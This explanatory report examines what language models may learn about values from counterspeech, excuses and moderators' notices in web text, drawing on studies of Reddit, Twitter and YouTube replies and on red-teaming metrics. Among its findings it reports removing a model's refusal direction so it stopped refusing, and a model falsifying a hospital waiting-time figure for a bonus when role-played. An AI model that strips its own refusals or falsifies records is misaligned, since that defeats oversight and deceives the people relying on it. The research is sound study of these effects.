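# What language models learn about values from human reactions to wrongdoing in web text

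## How a language model trains on people's reactions to wrongdoing

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text, most of it from the public web. That text includes people insulting, threatening, defrauding and inciting each other, along with other people's replies. Researchers have begun to ask how the replies affect a model, such as whether one trained on a slur followed by an objection makes different moral judgments, or refuses different requests, than one trained on the slur alone or on neither.

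Experiments that train models on altered text can show cause and effect, but most use synthetic documents, which a language model wrote to resemble ordinary web pages, and most of the models are small. Studies of what real people wrote mostly report correlations.

### Four kinds of reaction

In an invented thread on a town's web forum, a man writes that the families in the new hostel are vermin and that somebody should smash their windows. A teacher replies that two of the children are in her class, that the police have recorded no rise in crime on that street, and that he ought to be ashamed of himself. A third user says to go easy on the man because his shop was broken into last week and he's only venting. Then a moderator posts a notice that the comment has been removed under rule 2, which bans attacks on groups.

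The teacher rebuts the post by giving reasons why it is false. She also condemns it, which doesn't require reasons. Researchers call a reply like hers counterspeech because it challenges hateful speech without removing it. The third user excuses the post by more or less granting that it was wrong but arguing that the poster deserves less blame. The moderator moderates it by applying a rule, without explaining why the forum has that rule. Approval ("about time someone said it") falls outside these four kinds of reaction because it doesn't treat the post as wrongdoing.

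### The training stages and the loss

Developers build an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude in stages. The first stage, pretraining, uses by far the most text. The model is trained to predict what comes next at every point in a very large corpus. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and does not consistently answer questions. Many developers then add midtraining, which applies the same prediction task to a smaller set of selected documents. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant using example conversations, preferences between answers, and rewards.

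Forum threads reach a language model mainly through pretraining, which was by far the largest stage of training in *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026). The paper's models, with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), trained on 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text in pretraining and another 50 billion in midtraining. The example conversations that followed came to about 4 billion tokens, under one percent of the total, and a last step used 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers.

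The quantity that pretraining reduces is the next-token loss:

L = −Σ log p(x_t | x_<t)

Here x_t is the token at position t, x_<t is everything before it, and p is the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, the loss is measured in nats. The loss is 0 for a token the model assigned probability 1, 0.69 nats for a probability of one half, and 4.6 nats for one in a hundred.

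The sum covers the whole thread, so the man's "vermin" counts the same as the teacher's "ashamed", and no label marks which of the two a decent person would write. The model therefore learns to write like both of them, and to produce the excuse and the notice too. Because each prediction uses only earlier text, training on the teacher's reply does not directly lower the probability of the post above it. Instead, the model learns from the reply what tends to follow such a post.

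Ordinary pretraining applies the loss to every token, but developers can exempt chosen ones. For example, in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) trained one comparison model with harmful documents still in the data but switched off the loss for every token in those documents.

### What silence and context do to the numbers

All the figures in this example are invented. Out of 100 offensive posts, 60 get no reply, 24 get one approving reply and 16 get one rebuttal. That leaves 40 replies to learn from, 16 of them rebuttals, so a model that fits the data rebuts in 40% of replies. If the choice of stance came down to a single token, each rebuttal would cost −ln 0.4 = 0.92 nats and each approving reply −ln 0.6 = 0.51. (In a real thread the cost spreads over whichever words give the stance away.)

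This calculation leaves out why 60 posts went unanswered. Suppose that everyone who read those 60 found them repellent and scrolled on. Then 76 of the 100 posts met with disapproval, but the model still rebuts in 40% of replies. A page that stops after the post may teach the model that such pages often stop there, but disgust that nobody typed can't affect the loss. Training also penalises a model for objecting more often than its data do. If it rebutted 80% of the time here, its average loss per reply would rise from 0.67 to 1.05 nats, because it would give approving replies too low a probability. The real shares vary, so researchers have to count them.

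Now let the page open with the header of a strictly moderated forum, and suppose that in such forums 80% of replies to offensive posts are rebuttals. After that header a well-fitted model gives a rebuttal a probability of 0.8, and the cost falls to 0.22 nats. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, put the general principle in an equation:

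p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz

Here u is the next utterance, c is the text so far, and z is the speaker's unseen state, including emotions, beliefs and goals. The text so far makes some speakers more likely than others, and each speaker has a way of replying. Suppose there are just two types, objectors who rebut 90% of the time and sympathisers who rebut 10% of the time. The first forum's 40% rebuttal rate then implies that 37.5% of repliers are objectors, and the moderated forum's 80% implies 87.5%. The header changes how likely a replier is to be an objector, while each type's rebuttal rate stays the same.

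Kang and colleagues tested how closely base models match human writing by having them continue 1,024 Reddit exchanges, eight times each, along with conversations from other sources. They compared the results with human-written text using MAUVE, which runs from 0 to 1 and approaches 1 when two collections of text are statistically indistinguishable. Base models reached 0.95 to 0.97 on Reddit and on two sets of chatbot conversations, and the assistant versions of the same models scored substantially lower. This observational comparison covers what people write in general and has no separate score for attitudes to wrongdoing. The researchers also left out deleted and removed comments, so the hostel thread would have lost its first post.

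*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) provides experimental support for the claim that context selects the voice. The researchers placed each page's web address before its text for the first 90% of pretraining and omitted it for the rest. They then had the model write short passages, either from an empty prompt or after the address en.wikipedia.org, and ran a toxicity classifier over 4,096 samples. The address lowered the average toxicity. It had a smaller effect in the same direction on an ordinarily trained model, which had presumably learned from Wikipedia addresses that already appear in web text. The comparison is causal, since the researchers changed the address and kept the model fixed, but it measures the toxicity of free-standing passages. The experiment didn't test whether a forum's name would shift the balance between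 rebuttal and approval, though that is a fair extrapolation.

### One character out of many

A base model can write as the bigot, the teacher, the apologist or the moderator, while a chatbot mostly speaks in one voice. In *The Persona Selection Model*, published by the AI company Anthropic, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) say this is because pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. One of their examples is forums, where a model has to simulate the people in a discussion, with their goals and dispositions, to predict how it continues. They credit the idea to Andreas and the pseudonymous writer janus (both 2022) and Shanahan and colleagues (2023), among others.

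Minder and colleagues define a persona as the characteristics that persist across one speaker's documents, such as traits, values and style. They think that post-training assembles the assistant from fragments of many speakers' personas, and that the assistant inherits whatever values those fragments carried.

Some of the support comes from measurements inside the networks. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) maps the internal activity for different roles and finds a main line of variation, with the Assistant towards one end. Marks and colleagues add that the same line exists in base models, where it seems to track helpful, professional human characters.

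They also say they are unsure how complete the account is, and they leave open whether the network might have some agency of its own behind the character. *Story Imprinting* (2026) trained models on stories about human characters, and the characters' traits turned up in the Assistant, which fits the theory. But many of the traits were arbitrary quirks, such as mentioning bees or crows after an unrelated trigger. It is hard to believe that any coherent character in the pretraining text had these quirks, so selection from existing characters can't easily explain them.

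If the view is even roughly right, the assistant is built from both the people who object to wrongdoing in web text and the people who excuse it. How much each group contributes may not depend only on how common it is, because post-training might bring out the teacher even if the corpus contains few people like her. Before post-training, a base model has what Tice and colleagues call an alignment prior, the distribution of aligned and misaligned behaviour it draws on when a prompt casts it as a particular character.

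### Recognising harm, judging it, refusing to help

Studies of what models learn about values measure several different things, including recognition, verdicts and refusals, and their results are easy to confuse. Recognition means that the model carries information separating harmful from harmless text, whether or not it uses that information in its replies. A verdict is an answer to a moral question, such as whether it was wrong to write a particular comment about a hostel. A refusal is a reply that declines a request, with or without a reason. A model can recognize that a request for an arson guide is harmful and say that arson is wrong when asked, but still write the guide.

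Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, found that language models can recognize a harmful request without refusing it. Across three assistants and 23 languages, the refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 87.9% in languages that are plentiful on the web to 43.9% in scarce ones such as Yoruba and Khmer. The researchers averaged the models' internal activity on harmful requests in the plentiful languages, did the same for harmless ones, and took the difference to get a "direction" from harmless to harmful. This direction still separated harmful from harmless requests in the scarce languages far better than chance, often in languages where refusal had collapsed. Adding more of the direction to the models' activity restored many of the missing refusals.

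A model can also refuse a request that it internally represents as harmless. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* describes a test of the difference between the two. The researchers added a question to harmless instructions, asking whether the instructions could cause harm, and the models answered "No". Pushing the models' internal activity along a harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", but a push along a refusal direction, which makes a model decline ordinary requests, generally left it at "No".

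A language model can still make moral judgments after it stops refusing requests. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) removed the refusal direction from an open model, OLMo-3. Its refusal rate dropped from 0.25 to zero, while its moral judgment hardly changed (0.73 against 0.75). Results on what refusal depends on differed in other model families, and in Llama it seemed to draw on broader moral content. Most refusal behaviour comes from post-training, though base models have a weak precursor of it.

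A model that judges an act correctly may still act wrongly itself. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) therefore asks models separately whether an act is morally right and what they would do. In one scenario from *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), a hospital clerk can record the true average waiting time, 38 minutes, or a false 29 that would earn a bonus and save jobs. OLMo-3 consistently chose the honest entry as an observer, but entered the false figure in 20 of 32 trials when cast as the clerk. It took the option it had judged wrong in about one in five of the scenarios that passed screening. Three of the five assistants in the study showed no detectable gap between judgment and action. Two of the five started from the same Llama weights, and only one of them had the gap, which points to post-training as the cause.

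The teacher in the hostel thread gives a verdict and her reasons for it, but she doesn't refuse anything, because nobody has asked her for help. If training on replies like hers affects whether a model refuses requests, the effect has to carry over from judging to refusing, and only an experiment that measures refusals can show that it does.

### Attack success rate

The usual measure of refusal under pressure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model fulfils. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 papers on such testing and found the measure in 66 of them, but little agreement on what counts as fulfilling a request. Some evaluators count any answer that doesn't refuse, while others count only output that could plausibly cause harm. Wan and colleagues ran eight evaluators on the same answers. For 520 answers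 from one Llama model, one evaluator gave a rate of 1.9% and another gave 7.7%, while a human annotator gave 5.0%.

The crudest evaluators search for stock refusal phrases. They would count an answer in the teacher's manner, which condemns the request and gives no help, as a successful attack if it contained none of those phrases. This matters for any experiment that trains on reactions, because the training may change how a model words its refusals as well as how often it refuses.

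Sampling rules move the number too. Minder and colleagues count an attack as successful if any one of five sampled answers complies. With an invented 10% chance of compliance per answer, and independent answers, that rule gives 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) adds the problem of judges that make mistakes. If the true rate is a, a judge that catches a share s of real successes and wrongly flags a share f of failures will report

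s·a + f·(1 − a)

Suppose, again with invented figures, that the true rate is 5%, and that the judge catches 90% of real cases (s) and wrongly flags 5% of the rest (f). The reported rate is then 9.25%, nearly double the true one. If the judge wrongly flags one model's answers more often than another's, the comparison between the two models is distorted even within a single study.

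## How people reply to offensive posts, and what models trained on the replies do

If a base model fits its training data well, it objects to offensive posts about as often as people in that data do, so the balance between objection and approval in the data matters. Measuring that balance is laborious because readers have to decide which posts are offensive and what each reply means. The most direct early attempt, *Just Say No* by Baheti, Sap and colleagues (2021), compared replies from Reddit users with replies from models trained on Reddit. Most of the paper's evidence is correlational.

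### The ToxiChat threads

Baheti and colleagues built ToxiChat, a labelled collection of 2,000 Reddit threads from May to October 2019. Half of the threads came from anywhere on Reddit and half from ten forums with many offensive threads. The researchers chose 1,000 of the threads at random. Offensive comments are rare in a random sample, so they chose the other 1,000 from threads whose last comment a classifier had flagged as offensive.

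Two models then generated the next comment in each thread. DialoGPT, with 345 million parameters, was trained on 147 million Reddit threads, after its developers removed threads containing offensive phrases. GPT-3, a general-purpose model with 175 billion parameters, was given each thread below a line introducing it as a Reddit conversation.

Five crowdworkers labelled each thread. They marked whether each comment was offensive (toxic, rude or disrespectful towards a person or group) and whether it agreed with, disagreed with or was neutral towards each comment above it. A comment counted as offensive or as agreeing if at least two of the five marked it that way.

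Reddit users agreed with 41.62% of the offensive comments they replied to and 12.89% of the safe ones. The researchers then trained classifiers on the labels for offensiveness and agreement and ran them on 5 million threads from the same six months. In those threads, users agreed with offensive comments about three times as often as with safe ones.

Half of the threads came from forums picked for their offensiveness, so the 41.62% does not apply to Reddit as a whole. "Offensive" also covers more than bigotry. One of the paper's examples is a rant about a basketball player who fakes fouls. Another, in a screenshot of the labelling screen, is a comment calling Alabama "a garbage state" because of a law that lets rapists share custody of the children they father. If the crowdworkers marked that comment as offensive, a reply agreeing with it would count as agreement with an offensive comment,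 even though both people were condemning something they thought was wrong.

Both models agreed with offensive comments almost twice as often as with safe ones, the same tendency people showed, but weaker. Only 3.35% of DialoGPT's offensive replies contained profanity, against 39.59% for GPT-3 and 66.47% for people, probably because offensive phrases had been removed from its training data. Even with that filtering, DialoGPT still agreed more often with offensive comments. Baheti and colleagues conclude that the models learned this tendency from Reddit. That is plausible, but they didn't test it by training a second DialoGPT without the approving replies.

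### Training a model to stop agreeing

The researchers did run a smaller experiment on DialoGPT. They took about 250,000 of the 5 million threads, those whose last reply their classifiers could label with confidence, and trained the model further on selected ones. They trained one version only on replies that were safe and neutral. They trained another on mixed replies, each with a label in front, and then supplied the "safe" and "neutral" labels when generating answers.

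Human judges compared four models' replies to 250 offensive threads. Training on safe, neutral replies cut the share of replies that agreed with the thread from 21.2% to 17.2%, and the share that were offensive from 26.0% to 18.4%. The labels had less effect on offensiveness and none on agreement. Blender, a Facebook chatbot trained on Reddit and then on polite conversations, gave the fewest offensive replies (13.6%) but agreed the most (26.0%), often with openers like "I know right?". Training a chatbot to be pleasant may also make it more likely to agree with offensive posts.

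None of this made DialoGPT much more likely to object to offensive comments. The best version disagreed with 8.4% of them, up from 7.2%. The researchers' classifier had confidently labelled only about 10,000 replies in the 5 million threads as disagreement, and they left these out of the training data. The classifier was bad at spotting disagreement, scoring 0.35 out of 1 on neighbouring comments on F1, a measure that counts both missed cases and false alarms. Reddit must therefore have contained more disagreement than it found, but anyone who wanted to train a model on those objections would have had trouble finding them.

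These models are long out of date, but studies of their immediate successors found related problems. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022) tested a conversational version of DeepMind's Gopher model in adversarial dialogues and found that the more offensive turns there had been in a row, the more likely the next turn was to be offensive. In *COLD* (2022), a Chinese model called CPM-Generate produced offensive text after 43.43% of offensive prompts, compared with 32.14% of prompts overall. Prompts that opposed bias also led to more offensive output than other harmless prompts. The paper attributes this to the prompts naming targeted groups and using negative words, so the model apparently responded to their subject rather than their stance.

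None of these systems had the post-training of a current assistant. The base models that Kang and colleagues tested in 2026 imitate Reddit far more closely than DialoGPT did. This is a reason to expect that they also copy Reddit's pattern of agreement, but Kang and colleagues did not score agreement.

### How often hateful posts draw counterspeech

Studies that count counterspeech directly give rates from about 7% to over 95%. Much of the spread must come from how the researchers chose the posts.

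For *Thou Shalt Not Hate*, Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2018) searched YouTube for phrases such as "I hate Jews" and selected videos that attacked Jews, Black people or LGBT people. Their annotators read 13,924 comments made directly on the videos and classed 49.5% as counterspeech. In *Analyzing the hate and counter speech accounts on Twitter*, a largely overlapping team, Mathew, Kumar and colleagues (2018), found that 75.39% of 1,711 replies to 558 hateful tweets were counterspeech. But they considered only tweets with at least two replies, so tweets that started arguments were more likely to be included than tweets that people ignored.

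Counterspeech is scarce in forums devoted to hate. In *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers*, Hickey, Fessler and colleagues (2024) had annotators label 336 replies to newcomers in such forums on Reddit. About 7% were counterspeech, though not all of the newcomers had written something hateful. In a much larger set, which the researchers labeled with an automatic detector, newcomers who had written something hateful were 13.5 times as likely to draw counterspeech as those who had not. By contrast, *Counterspeech for Mitigating the Influence of Media Bias* (2025) counts 95.7% of the replies to offensive comments on news articles as counterspeech, which is hard to believe as a rate for news sites in general.

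So there's no single figure to compare with ToxiChat's 41.62% agreement. The mix of sites in a training corpus determines which of these rates its text reflects.

People who object to hateful posts also differ from the people who write them. On Twitter, accounts that had posted hateful tweets were older, tweeted more and had more followers for their age, while those that had posted counterspeech scored higher on agreeableness and used more words about government and law. Some hateful accounts also rebuked other people's hate, using hostile language 55% of the time. Both hate and counterspeech can come from organised groups, which *Impact and dynamics of hate and counter speech online* (Garland, Young and colleagues, 2020) studied in 180,000 political conversations on German Twitter.

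Annotators don't always agree on what counterspeech is. The usual measure of their agreement corrects for luck:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which two annotators agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. On YouTube the annotators agreed on 90.23% of comments, for a κ of 0.804. On Twitter they agreed on 81.35% of replies, but κ was only 0.46, partly because two people who each called a random three-quarters of replies counterspeech would agree 62.5% of the time. Hickey and colleagues' three annotators reached 0.52 on a related measure. ToxiChat's crowdworkers had the lowest score, 0.22 for stance on another such scale, though any two of them gave the same label 85.1% of the time. An in-house annotator's careful labels for 40 threads closely matched the crowd's combined labels, so the combined labels are more trustworthy than any one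 worker's.

### Silence as a selection effect

Baheti and colleagues suspect that Reddit users hesitate to engage with an offensive comment unless they agree with it, which would leave mostly sympathisers among the people who reply. A little algebra shows how strong such an effect could be. Let q be the share of readers who approve of a post, and let r_a and r_d be the chances that an approving and a disapproving reader will reply. The share of approval among the replies is then

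q·r_a / (q·r_a + (1 − q)·r_d)

If, hypothetically, only 20% of readers approve of an offensive post but they are four times as likely to reply as the others, half of the replies will be approving. The share would be the same if readers were evenly split and equally likely to reply. Neither a model trained on the replies nor a researcher who has only the text can distinguish these two audiences.

Baheti and colleagues did not test their explanation, and other studies provide only indirect evidence for it. Silence is common. Mathew and colleagues' search for hateful tweets returned about 578,000, but only 13,321 remained after they dropped those that were not in English or had fewer than two replies. On YouTube, counterspeech got many more likes than other comments, which suggests that people who didn't comment tended to side with the objectors. A corpus containing only comment text omits those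 likes.

People have good reasons not to reply to offensive posts, including the emotional burden of confronting hostile people and the risk of retaliation (Cima, Miaschi and colleagues, 2026, *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*). But *Can NLP Tackle Hate Speech in the Real World?* (Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of crowdworkers in which 94% had come across hate speech online and 70% had at some point responded to it.

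The pattern could also arise because like-minded people gather in the same forums, and replies may strengthen that sorting. Hickey and colleagues compared 16,513 matched sets of newcomers who had posted hate speech in 104 hate forums. Those who received counterspeech were about two percentage points less likely to post in another thread there, while those who received hateful replies were about three points more likely to. The study was observational, though the researchers matched the newcomers on thirteen characteristics. If the replies caused these differences, some people who meet objections leave and some who are encouraged stay, so the forum's later threads contain more agreement than its early ones. Moderators also change the record by removing posts and banning users.

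### Hostility, repeated slurs and taking sides

The survey *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection and Counterspeech Generation* (2026) defines counterspeech as non-aggressive and informed, but much of what people write in reply to hate is neither. The two Mathew studies sorted counterspeech by form, and the table gives each form's share of the counterspeech they found. One comment can combine several forms, so the YouTube column adds up to more than 100%. The Twitter column leaves out images and a miscellaneous category.

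| Form of counterspeech | YouTube (6,898 comments) | Twitter (1,290 replies) |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile language | 40% | 28% |
| Denouncing the post as hateful | 19% | 10% |
| Humour | 16% | 10% |
| Pointing out hypocrisy | 15% | 14% |
| Kind, polite or empathetic tone | 13% | 14% |
| Presenting facts | 11% | 11% |
| Warning of consequences | 11% | 5% |
| Claiming a shared identity | 8% | 4% |

Hostility is much more common in replies to offensive posts than either facts or kindness, which a developer might most want a model to learn. *Dialogues of Dissent* (2025), another study of Twitter, found that people replying to hateful tweets almost never portrayed the other side positively.

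In the hate forums that Hickey and colleagues studied, counterspeech scored 88% higher for toxicity than replies that were neither hateful nor counterspeech, though lower than hate speech itself. Because a classifier can rate a reply as toxic when it quotes a slur in order to reject it, they deleted quoted text, replaced common slurs with neutral words and measured again. The scores hardly changed, which means the objectors' own words were rude.

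When counterspeech is polite, the bigger difficulty may be that it repeats the hateful claims it answers. In *A Multi-Stage Agentic Framework for Effective Counter-Narrative Generation and Refinement*, Kronfeld, Gogawale and colleagues (2026) scored 180 replies from each of two datasets that staff at non-governmental organisations had written or edited. Average toxicity was low, at 0.076 and 0.062 on a scale from 0 to 1. But a second classifier, built to detect offensive language, gave both sets an average of 0.745. Kronfeld and colleagues think the restated claims raised this score, though they didn't test this by removing the claims. Data filters can make the same mistake and discard counterspeech as hate. If the counterspeech stays in the training data, the next-token loss trains the model on both the restated claim and the answer.

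Models trained on replies that repeat offensive language can repeat it too. *CrowdCounter* (2024) includes sample replies from models trained to produce counterspeech. One spells out a slur for Pakistanis while explaining that it is offensive, and another says only "You are a disgrace."

A third worry is that objectors often attack the poster's side. Mathew and colleagues quote one such comment as an example of pointing out hypocrisy. It answers a pastor's attack on gay people by accusing Christians in general of following only the parts of the Bible that support their bigotry. The comment defends one group by insulting another, and a model trained on enough comments like it might learn that insulting some groups is acceptable. There is much less evidence for this worry than for the one about hostility, because neither the counts of each form of counterspeech nor the toxicity scores measure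 how often objectors insult the poster's side.

Rudeness doesn't seem to help with human readers either. In *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions*, Lasser, Herderich and colleagues (2023) studied more than 130,000 Twitter discussions and found the least hate after replies that gave a simple opinion without insults, whether or not facts backed it up. This is a correlation among people, and it may not apply to what a language model learns from such replies.

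### Counterspeech written to order

Researchers who train models to write counterspeech mostly avoid using replies that people posted unprompted. The best-known dataset, CONAN (2019), contains hateful messages and replies in English, French and Italian, both written by staff at non-governmental organisations. For Multi-Target CONAN (MultiCONAN, 2021), a language model produced drafts and staff corrected them. The Reddit intervention dataset (2019) uses real hateful comments, but crowdworkers wrote the replies on request. In all three, people wrote or corrected the replies because they were assigned to, which removes most of the insults and the selection effect that arises when people choose whether to reply.

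Dinkar and colleagues reviewed 74 studies of counterspeech and found that nearly half reused existing datasets, with the CONAN family accounting for 66% of that reuse. The datasets don't record how many followers the hateful poster had, how far the post had spread or whether the reply was meant for the poster, the target or bystanders. Staff at the five organisations they consulted thought these details mattered. Some would use sarcasm against someone with a large following, but would try to get a young person with few followers to reflect ("What if this was your sister?"). A model trained only on the posts and replies can't learn when to use each approach.

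Cima and colleagues provide causal evidence of what training on these datasets does, although they started with a finished assistant, a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters. They first found that 19.36% of ordinary comment-and-reply pairs from five political forums on Reddit exceeded the toxicity threshold, compared with 4.95% in MultiCONAN and 1.46% in the Reddit interventions. They then trained versions of the assistant on different combinations of these datasets and had each version answer the same 128 toxic comments.

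Without extra training, none of the assistant's replies crossed the toxicity threshold, and all of them contained some sign of intervening, such as an instruction to the poster or an appeal to a norm. After training on MultiCONAN, 82.8% of its replies had no such sign. The replies in that dataset argue against the hateful claim without addressing the person who made it, and the model learned to do the same. Adding the ordinary Reddit pairs raised the share of toxic replies from 0.8% to 13.3%. Even though the Reddit interventions were clean, a version trained on them and shown the poster's earlier comments gave toxic replies 5.5% of the time and showed no sign of intervening 35.9% of the time. In a survey with about 2,400 people in each of two groups, participants found the retrained versions they saw more human but less adequate and less persuasive than the original.

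So a few thousand human-written examples can make an assistant worse at objecting. Counterspeech may have a different effect in pretraining, when the model hasn't yet been trained to be polite and the replies are a tiny part of a huge corpus. *Assessing the Human Likeness of AI-Generated Counterspeech* (2024) uses more natural text, 29,181 Reddit pairs of a hateful post and a reply that counters it, but uses it for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, to compare machine-written replies with human ones.

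No experiment seems to have added natural, human-written counterspeech to a pretraining corpus, or removed it, and then measured the model's moral judgments or refusals. One obstacle would be finding the replies. Hickey and colleagues built a detector that was right about 81% of the time when it labelled a reply as counterspeech, but they tuned it to avoid false alarms, so it misses some real cases. It would be good enough for collecting examples to add, but using it to remove counterspeech would leave an unknown amount in the corpus. If the model then behaved as before, the leftover replies might be the reason.

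## Moderators' notices, forum rules and public verdicts

Moderators' decisions are easier to find in a corpus than counterspeech, because forum software marks where a comment was removed, while people word counterspeech however they like. On one very large Reddit forum, ordinary users tag their moral verdicts with standard abbreviations. Researchers have collected millions of these decisions and trained classifiers to predict them. Nobody seems to have compared language models pretrained with and without them, so their effect on a model's values can only be inferred.

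### What moderators remove

Reddit has over a million forums, and the volunteers who moderate each one enforce its own rules as well as the site's. For *The Internet's Hidden Rules* (2018), Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues studied which norms the forums share. They logged comments as people posted them from May 2016 to March 2017, then checked each one again 24 hours later. If a moderator had removed a comment, Reddit returned only "[removed]", so the researchers retrieved the original from their log. After cleaning the data, they had 2,831,664 removed comments from 100 forums.

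The researchers trained a separate classifier for each forum on its removed comments and an equal number that had stayed up. Comparing the removed comments directly would mostly have shown what each forum talks about, since a rude comment on a basketball forum is still about basketball. The researchers ran all 100 classifiers over all 2.8 million comments to estimate what each forum's moderators would have done with comments from the other forums. They then grouped the forums whose classifiers made similar predictions and sorted the comments these classifiers agreed on into 100 topics. Three annotators read examples from each topic and named the norm the comments broke, though for 32 topics they couldn't identify one.

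Eight norms were near-universal, meaning at least 96 of the 100 classifiers predicted removal. They include bans on misogynistic slurs, racist and homophobic hate speech, personal attacks and abuse of moderators. Another 21 norms held within groups of forums. For example, one group's moderators removed comments that only said thank you, and another's removed jokes. The other 15 were local, such as a norm against high-school science theories on r/askscience.

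These norms were inferred from the predictions of classifiers that were only moderately accurate, with an average F1 of 0.71 on their own forums. The classifiers also relied mainly on individual words and short phrases, which makes obscene vocabulary the easiest violation for 96 of them to agree on. Hostility towards Muslims and immigrants was identified as a norm violation on just three forums, all for videos and pictures. The example given complains about importing "rubbish" from other countries and contains no slur, so the classifiers may have missed similar comments that moderators on the other 97 forums would not have allowed.

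Some of the norms work against people who object to what others say. On r/creepyPMs, a support forum, the classifier flagged comments that argued with earlier posters or called out their flaws. In two groups totaling 49 forums, the classifiers flagged comments that merely disagreed with somebody's opinion. Under these norms, a rebuttal can break a rule as easily as an insult can, though moderators may have good reasons for this, especially on a support forum.

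In *Decoding the Rule Book*, Kim, Beniwal and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the same removals and found that moderators on different forums enforce similar norms quite differently. When ChatGPT had to predict removals without knowing the forum, its F1 was 0.56. Giving it the forum's name raised this to 0.70, but adding the forum's written rules didn't improve it further (0.68). A much smaller model reached 0.81 after training on each forum's past removals. On r/Games, for instance, moderators often removed criticism of game companies, which is hard to predict from a rule about being civil or staying on topic.

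Kim and colleagues also looked at comments containing the word "mod", short for moderator, in a dataset with equal numbers of removed and surviving comments. In 16% of forums, more than 90% of the comments with this word had been removed. They put the usual removal rate on Reddit at about 5%, and adjusting for that turns 90% into about 32%, which is still six times the usual rate. Of 60 classifiers trained on the removals, 16 flagged all 50 neutral, machine-written comments that mentioned a mod. A language model could learn the same false association between talking about moderators and breaking rules.

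A removed comment is not necessarily offensive. *Multilingual Content Moderation* (Ye, Sikka and colleagues, 2023) covers 1.8 million comments from 56 Reddit forums in English, German, French and Spanish. Moderators had removed 1.84% of them. Annotators read a sample and judged 72% of the removed comments not offensive, compared with 80% of those left up. On a forum for Halo fans, one removed comment expressed disappointment with a Halo games console.

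If those shares held for the whole collection, moderators removed fewer than 3% of the offensive comments. "Offensive" must include a lot of mild rudeness, since it applied to a fifth of the comments left up. But even if a corpus recorded every removal, most offensive comments would carry no sign that a moderator disapproved.

### Matching notices to rules

When moderators remove a comment, some also post a notice identifying the rule it broke. In *Detecting Community Sensitive Norm Violations in Online Conversations*, Park, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2021) used these notices to build a dataset called NormVio. They collected recent comments by the moderators of Reddit's 100,000 most popular forums, picked out replies to removed comments, and kept only those that cited a rule by number ("this comment violates Rule 2") or quoted its exact text. For each notice, they then retrieved the conversation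 above it and searched the Pushshift archive for the removed comment.

This produced about 20,000 conversations that ended in a removed comment and 32,000 similar conversations in which the moderators had not stepped in. To sort the rules by type, the researchers trained classifiers on 3,789 rules labelled by hand for an earlier study. The table compares how common each type is among the forums' rules with how often moderators cited it. A rule can belong to several types, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

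| Type of rule | Share of rules | Share of removed comments |
|---|---|---|
| Incivility | 14% | 51% |
| Harassment | 6% | 14% |
| Spam | 26% | 12% |
| Format | 26% | 7% |
| Content (such as low quality or spoilers) | 18% | 7% |
| Off-topic | 12% | 7% |
| Hate speech | 3% | 4% |
| Trolling | 3% | 4% |
| Rules about voting and moderation | 5% | 3% |

Most forum rules concern housekeeping, while most of the notices concern how people treat each other. Two things may explain why this seems to conflict with the finding that 72% of removed comments aren't offensive. NormVio contains only removals that a moderator chose to explain in public, and moderators may not bother to explain why they deleted an advertisement. Ye and colleagues' annotators may also have missed rudeness that was obvious in the original conversation.

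Whether a comment in NormVio breaks a rule can depend on its context. One user wrote only that Linux rules, followed by a smiley, which counted as trolling because the forum was for Windows users. Another user's comment, laughing out loud at what they had just read, broke a civility rule because it answered a report that a man who had denied the pandemic had caught COVID-19. Park and colleagues' best classifier, which could use the context, reached an F1 of 0.79, about 50% higher than the scores of classifiers that saw only the comment.

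*Asking For It* (Samory, Pamfile and colleagues, 2025) uses moderation logs from Lemmy, a network of independently run forums that resembles Reddit but publishes a log of every moderator action. Its dataset contains 19,016 removed comments, each with the moderator's reason and the rules in force at the time, and 21,518 comments that had stayed up. The researchers trained small models to read a comment beside its forum's full list of rules and pick the one it broke, if any. The better version scored about 0.87 at telling removed comments from the rest. It did less well on forums and rules held out of training, though still better than earlier systems.

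The wording of the rules helped Samory and colleagues' models, though it hadn't helped ChatGPT in Kim and colleagues' test. The most likely reason is that ChatGPT was only given the rules, while Samory and colleagues' models had been trained on thousands of cases that paired a rule with a comment and a decision. If so, a model learns little about how moderators apply forum rules from the rules alone.

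### What an archive keeps

Ordinary web pages seldom preserve the comment, the rule and the decision together. A crawler that copies a page before a moderator acts will save the offensive comment without the notice, and one that copies it afterwards will save only the notice. An archive that stores each comment as it appears can hold both. Even with such an archive, Park and colleagues could not find 21,000 removed comments, slightly more than half of those they looked for.

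Moderators often remove replies too. Of the 4.6 million removed comments that Chandrasekharan and colleagues first collected, more than a million were replies to other removed comments. Moderators had told them that they often remove everything beneath an offending comment, and call such replies "children of the poisoned tree". In the hostel thread, the teacher's rebuttal could be removed along with the post she was answering. Nobody has counted how many of the removed replies were objections, but moderation can clearly remove counterspeech from the record.

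What a language model could learn from the remains follows from how pretraining works, although no training experiment has tested it. Call the removed comment x, the rest of the thread c and the notice n. If the page shows only a placeholder where x used to be, the model can at best learn an average over all the comments that might have stood there:

p(n | c) = Σ_x p(n | x, c) · p(x | c)
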